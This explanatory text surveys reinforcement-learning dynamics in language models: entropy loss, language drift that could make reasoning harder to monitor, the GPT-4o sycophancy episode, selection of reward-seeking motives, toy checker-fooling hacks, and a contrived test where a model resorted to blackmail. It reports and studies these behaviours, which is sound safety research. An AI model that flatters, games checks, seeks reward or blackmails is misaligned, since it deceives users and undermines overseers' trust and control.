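Entropy falls when the more likely responses are also the better ones. In the example with four equally likely responses, the covariance starts at zero because all the log-probabilities are equal. After one step, the better responses are more likely, and every later step lowers the entropy. It drops from 1.39 to 0.95 by the time the step sizes add up to 1.

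Entropy can rise at first if the policy usually gives a bad answer. For example, if a wrong answer has probability 90% and reward 0, and a right answer has probability 10% and reward 1, the covariance between log-probability and reward is −0.20. Entropy then grows until the two answers are equally likely, and falls afterwards. Learning to prefer good answers therefore involves some loss of variety, which does no harm for a sum with one correct result. The loss matters more when a prompt has many good answers, such as a request for a poem, or when the policy loses alternatives before it has tried them enough.

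Rare good answers are the most at risk of being lost. If an answer has a probability of 0.001 and the policy writes 16 responses each time it sees the prompt, the chance that the answer appears at least once is 1.6%. Over ten passes through the data, the chance is only 15%, even if the answer's probability stays the same. Meanwhile, other good answers gain probability, which usually makes the rare one rarer.

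Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the loss in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, which covers RLVR on models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. Without any countermeasure, entropy fell steeply at the start. About three quarters of the total loss, and a similar share of the gain in accuracy, came in the first twelfth of training. Accuracy $R$ closely followed a simple curve:

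$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data. With $a=0.1$ and $b=0.6$, for example, accuracy would be 33% at an entropy of 1 and would reach its maximum of 50% at an entropy of zero. As accuracy rises, the policy's outputs become less varied, until little variety is left. The curve alone doesn't show that keeping entropy high would raise the maximum accuracy, since entropy and accuracy could both simply reflect how far training has gone.

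The team's remedies are better evidence on that point. The team found that the covariance stayed mostly positive during training and that a small fraction of tokens had covariances far above the average. Clip-Cov removes some of these tokens from the gradient, while KL-Cov applies a KL penalty only to the tokens with the highest covariance. With these remedies, entropy stayed higher, and average accuracy beat GRPO's by 2.0 points for a model with 7 billion weights and 6.4 points for one with 32 billion.

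Every remedy has a drawback. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov limit updates on tokens that are both likely and well rewarded, which the policy would otherwise learn fastest, and each adds a setting to tune. An entropy bonus also raises the probability of implausible tokens. A KL penalty on the whole policy limits the reward it can reach. DAPO's higher clipping limit lets rare tokens gain more probability, but only after the policy has sampled them. Sampling more responses directly raises the chance of finding rare answers but takes a lot of computation. A 95% chance of seeing an answer with a probability of 0.001 requires about 3,000 responses to the same prompt.

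Developers can also add variety before reinforcement learning begins. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, tested this on a model with 1.5 billion weights, using arithmetic with unfamiliar symbols. In "evaluation" problems, the model applied a series of operations to a known number, which suits working forwards. In "inversion" problems, it had to recover an unknown starting number from the result, which suits working backwards. The team fine-tuned one version of the model on forward solutions, one on backward solutions and one on a random mixture of both, then trained each with GRPO on longer problems.

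All three versions started at about 80% accuracy on short problems. After GRPO, the forward-only version levelled off at about 60% on longer problems and the backward-only version at about 50%. The version that had seen both methods reached at least 95%, mainly because it learned which method suited each type of problem. When evaluation problems made up 75% or 90% of the training set, the share of forward solutions rose to match. Forward reasoning has a positive covariance with reward on evaluation problems and a negative one on inversion problems, so its overall share depends on the mix of prompts.

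The team saw no new methods emerge during reinforcement learning, which is consistent with the rule that updates can only reinforce behaviour the model already produces. But the experiment used one small model and one artificial task, and a long response can combine familiar steps in an unfamiliar way. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) cites other work in which models developed new behaviour during RLVR on unfamiliar reasoning tasks.

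### Drift away from ordinary language

Sullivan and Koller study how the wording of a model's reasoning changes when the reward depends only on the final answer. They use the term "language drift" for new linguistic habits that human readers find odd or even illegible. One of their examples, in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, is "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means only owners can merge. Severe drift would make it harder to monitor a model by reading its reasoning.

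They define drift as the average divergence between human language and the policy:

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

The divergence becomes large when the policy assigns very low probability to text that people would write. Sullivan and Koller prove that it has no upper limit under RLVR when only the final answer is rewarded. The policy can then make ordinary reasoning arbitrarily improbable without losing reward, as long as its answers stay correct. Supervised fine-tuning limits the divergence, because the training loss would grow without bound as the probability of any text that could appear in the dataset approached zero.

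This result describes what can happen during training, not what training usually causes. Under the covariance rule, training has no consistent effect on how often a model uses wording that doesn't affect the answer, but that frequency can still change by chance or as a side effect of changes to other behaviours.

Under a further theorem, any limit on drift also limits the highest reachable reward. This doesn't prove that higher reward must make reasoning less readable, because drift is measured on answers as well as reasoning. Suppose people answer a question correctly half the time. If a policy keeps their reasoning word for word but gives the right answer 99% of the time, its drift is 1.6, and at 99.99% it is 3.9. As that rate approaches 100%, drift grows without limit. Sullivan and Koller reply that if correct answers followed faulty reasoning, the words would have changed their meaning.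 But a policy could also get more reward by choosing sound, readable reasoning more often than people do, which the theorem doesn't rule out.

Their experiments compared RLVR with supervised fine-tuning on school mathematics, using three base models of 1 to 1.5 billion weights and five runs per model and method. To measure legibility, they gave other models part of the reasoning, without the question, and had them predict the trained model's final answer. The table gives the area between the two methods' legibility curves. A negative value means the RLVR models' reasoning was harder to follow.

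| Base model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after RLVR | Legibility, best checkpoints | Legibility, matched accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The starting accuracies include problems that a model answered correctly before going on to invent another question. Qwen could already solve most of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop. Llama and Gemma had more to learn, and their reasoning drifted. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift is a side effect of discovering new behaviour. The results fit that conclusion, but Qwen is the only contrasting case, and it differs from the other two models in more than its skill at mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning also trained the models to imitate tidy written solutions, which may explain part of its advantage in legibility.

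For Llama and Gemma, models from separate RLVR runs also had more trouble following one another's reasoning than models from separate supervised runs did, which suggests that each RLVR run drifted in its own direction. In a toy project, *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) trained a Qwen model with 2 billion weights 60 times on the same prompts in the same order. The model chose its own rewards, and the runs produced models with very different personalities. Some claimed to have human feelings, and one praised its own answers as "full Band 10/10". Self-chosen rewards change along with the policy, so these runs had more room to diverge than runs with a fixed reward would.

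Attempts to prevent drift can reduce performance. Sullivan and Koller cite DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. A penalty for mixing languages made the text more readable but lowered accuracy. They also cite a 2025 study by Jose, who found that removing illegible passages from models' reasoning considerably harmed performance, so at least some of those passages were useful to the models.

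### Measuring the pressure on a trait

Most arguments about which traits reinforcement learning favours have been qualitative. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, December 2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition (TSD), a formal framework that measures the training pressures behind a change in how often a model shows a trait. The researchers tested it on several reinforcement-learning pipelines and models. They aim to find the pressures that make harmful traits more common, so that developers can remove those pressures instead of suppressing the traits.

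The covariance between a behaviour and reward determines how strongly the idealised update favours that behaviour, and a developer can estimate it from an ordinary batch. Suppose five of eight responses to a prompt flatter the user and earn an average reward of 1.9, while the other three average 1.1. The covariance is 0.625 × 0.375 × 0.8, or about 0.19. A single group of responses is too noisy to rely on, so the developer would average the covariances from many prompts. Each covariance has to compare responses to the same prompt, because a policy may flatter more on prompts where rewards are high for other reasons.

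A trait such as flattery can have a positive covariance with reward either because the reward model gives flattery itself a higher score or because flattering responses also tend to be accurate. A developer could tell these cases apart by comparing the rewards for responses that differ only in flattery. The difference would be 1 in the first example and 0 in the example where only accuracy counts. Changing the reward model would help in the first case, but in the second the developer would have to change how the policy writes, for instance with more examples of plain, accurate answers.

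### The GPT-4o sycophancy episode

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after the release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI judged that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward, which had limited sycophancy, and noted that user ratings can favour agreeable responses.

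When rewards are combined in a weighted sum, their covariances with a trait combine with the same weights, so a modest change in the weights can make a declining trait grow. Suppose sycophancy has a covariance of −0.1 with the main reward and 0.3 with user ratings. If ratings make up 20% of the total, the combined covariance is 0.8 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × 0.3 = −0.02, and sycophancy slowly declines. At 30%, it is +0.02, and sycophancy grows. OpenAI has not published such figures, and the same update included several other changes, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

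OpenAI released the new version after its offline evaluations looked good and people who tried it seemed to like it. A few expert testers felt that its tone was slightly off, but none of the company's release tests measured sycophancy. A trial that counts users' approval has the same bias as a reward built from users' approval, so it is a poor way to detect this kind of failure.

### Selection of motives

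The behavioural selection model extends the argument from visible traits to the reasoning behind them, predicting that reinforcement learning strengthens patterns of thought that lead to well-rewarded behaviour, starting from those the language model already has. Much of the discussion concerns reward-seeking, in which a model habitually reasons about how to earn reward and acts on that reasoning. A reward-seeker would do well in training but might behave badly when the reward differs from what the developer intended.

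*Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, turns this into a toy model. On each task, the policy reasons about reward with probability $p$, and its expected reward is

$$J=p\,s+(1-p)\,\ell$$

where $s$ is its average reward when it does so and $\ell$, the "local skill", is its average reward when it doesn't. If a logit sets $p$, the slope of $J$ with respect to that logit is $p(1-p)(s-\ell)$, the covariance from the rule for yes-or-no traits. The local skill also improves with training, so reward-seeking has to spread before its advantage disappears.

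The number of different training tasks can determine whether reward-seeking or task-specific skills come to dominate. If a habit of reasoning about reward carries over from one task to another while task-specific skills mostly don't, every new task strengthens the habit. In the simulations, reward-seeking became dominant once training was diverse enough, and a policy that rarely sought reward at the start needed more diversity. The boundary between the two outcomes was roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales.

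The result depends heavily on the toy model's assumptions. The model treats reward-seeking as a single quantity that a response either has or lacks, and it adds up the effects of different tasks. Commenters objected that it includes no penalty for learning or using a skill, and that ordinary abilities such as arithmetic also carry over between tasks. If local skills transfer just as well, task diversity no longer favours reward-seeking in the same way. According to the post, the details should not be taken seriously until experiments have tested them.

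Evidence from real models is mixed. *Physics of RL* reports that reward-seeking reasoning has emerged without anyone intending it. But in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) used Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, to try to reproduce a related result from Apollo Research and OpenAI, and found no such effect. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several motives that training could favour, and calls it "far from certain" that any of them will arise.

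Geodesic's toy policy shows that how often a behaviour occurs at the start can matter more at first than its reward. Honest attempts at a task succeed 80% of the time, while a hack that fools the checker always earns a reward of 1. Suppose the policy makes an honest attempt 30% of the time, hacks 5% of the time and otherwise fails. The average reward is 0.29, so a plain gradient step raises the honest logit by 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.153 and the hacking logit by only 0.05 × 0.71 = 0.036, even though hacking earns a higher reward. Later, with 94% honest attempts and 5% hacks, the average reward is 0.802. Honest attempts now earn slightly less than average, and hacking begins to gain on them. A policy that looks safe midway through training may therefore change if training continues.

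Some motives don't affect the reward. Geodesic also simulates "aligned" and "misaligned" patterns of thought that behave identically on the training tasks and differently elsewhere. Both earn the same average reward, so whichever is more common at the start tends to dominate. The training curves looked the same in every run, although the policies behaved differently on new tasks. A developer could measure every covariance on the training data and still miss this difference.

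### Rewarding good traits directly

If unwanted traits can grow because they earn reward, developers can also reward the traits they want. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They wrote realistic conversations in which pressure, uncertainty or competing incentives made it hard to be truthful, fair or open to correction. They mixed a small amount of these conversations into ordinary reinforcement learning and compared the trained model with one trained without them using the same amount of computation.

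The model trained on the conversations did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of deception, honesty and reward hacking, though this count doesn't show how large the gains were. Many of the tests covered subjects and grading methods that the training had not used. A version trained only on health conversations also improved on tests outside health, and one trained without health or science material still improved on health. The covariance rule explains why rewarded traits become more common in the training conversations. Their growth elsewhere requires spillover, and these results are among the clearest evidence that it can be broad and useful.

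The trained model was also harder to push toward harmful behaviour. Prompts to adopt a harmful persona affected it less than the comparison model, while prompts for helpful behaviour worked equally well on both. Later fine-tuning on bad medical advice also had less effect on it, especially on tests unrelated to health. But the comparison model in the fine-tuning test had undergone no reinforcement learning, so the resistance might come from reinforcement learning in general, as Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge.

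OpenAI did not release its training data, so Samyani and Jozdien (2026) built their own in *Beneficial Trait RL*. They reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, with 100 steps of GRPO. Two newer models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their synthetic data was not good enough for those models, or that the models had less room to improve.

### Traits with other origins

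A trait in a finished model need not come from reinforcement learning. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Google's Gemini that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning. This model expressed negative emotions, was confused about the date and resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test. They traced the date confusion and the blackmail largely to the teacher model whose responses it had learned to imitate. Removing some small sets of prompts from the training data left these two traits in place, but having a different teacher answer the same prompts made the traits disappear. Reinforcement learning could still be the indirect source if it had shaped the teacher.

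Side effects are also hard to predict. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)* (megasilverfist, 2026) describes a contest to forecast how training a model towards or away from each of 24 tendencies would change the others. The best entries had a rank correlation of about 0.3 with the results, where 0 means no information and the highest achievable value was 0.85. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, but reinforcement learning changes the same shared weights, so its side effects may be just as hard to predict.

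Even developers who can inspect the training data may be unable to explain why a model has a trait. Filtering out responses that show an unwanted trait often fails to remove it from the trained model. Engels and Nanda discuss seven possible reasons, but they don't know exactly which examples, or features of those examples, transfer the trait to the model.
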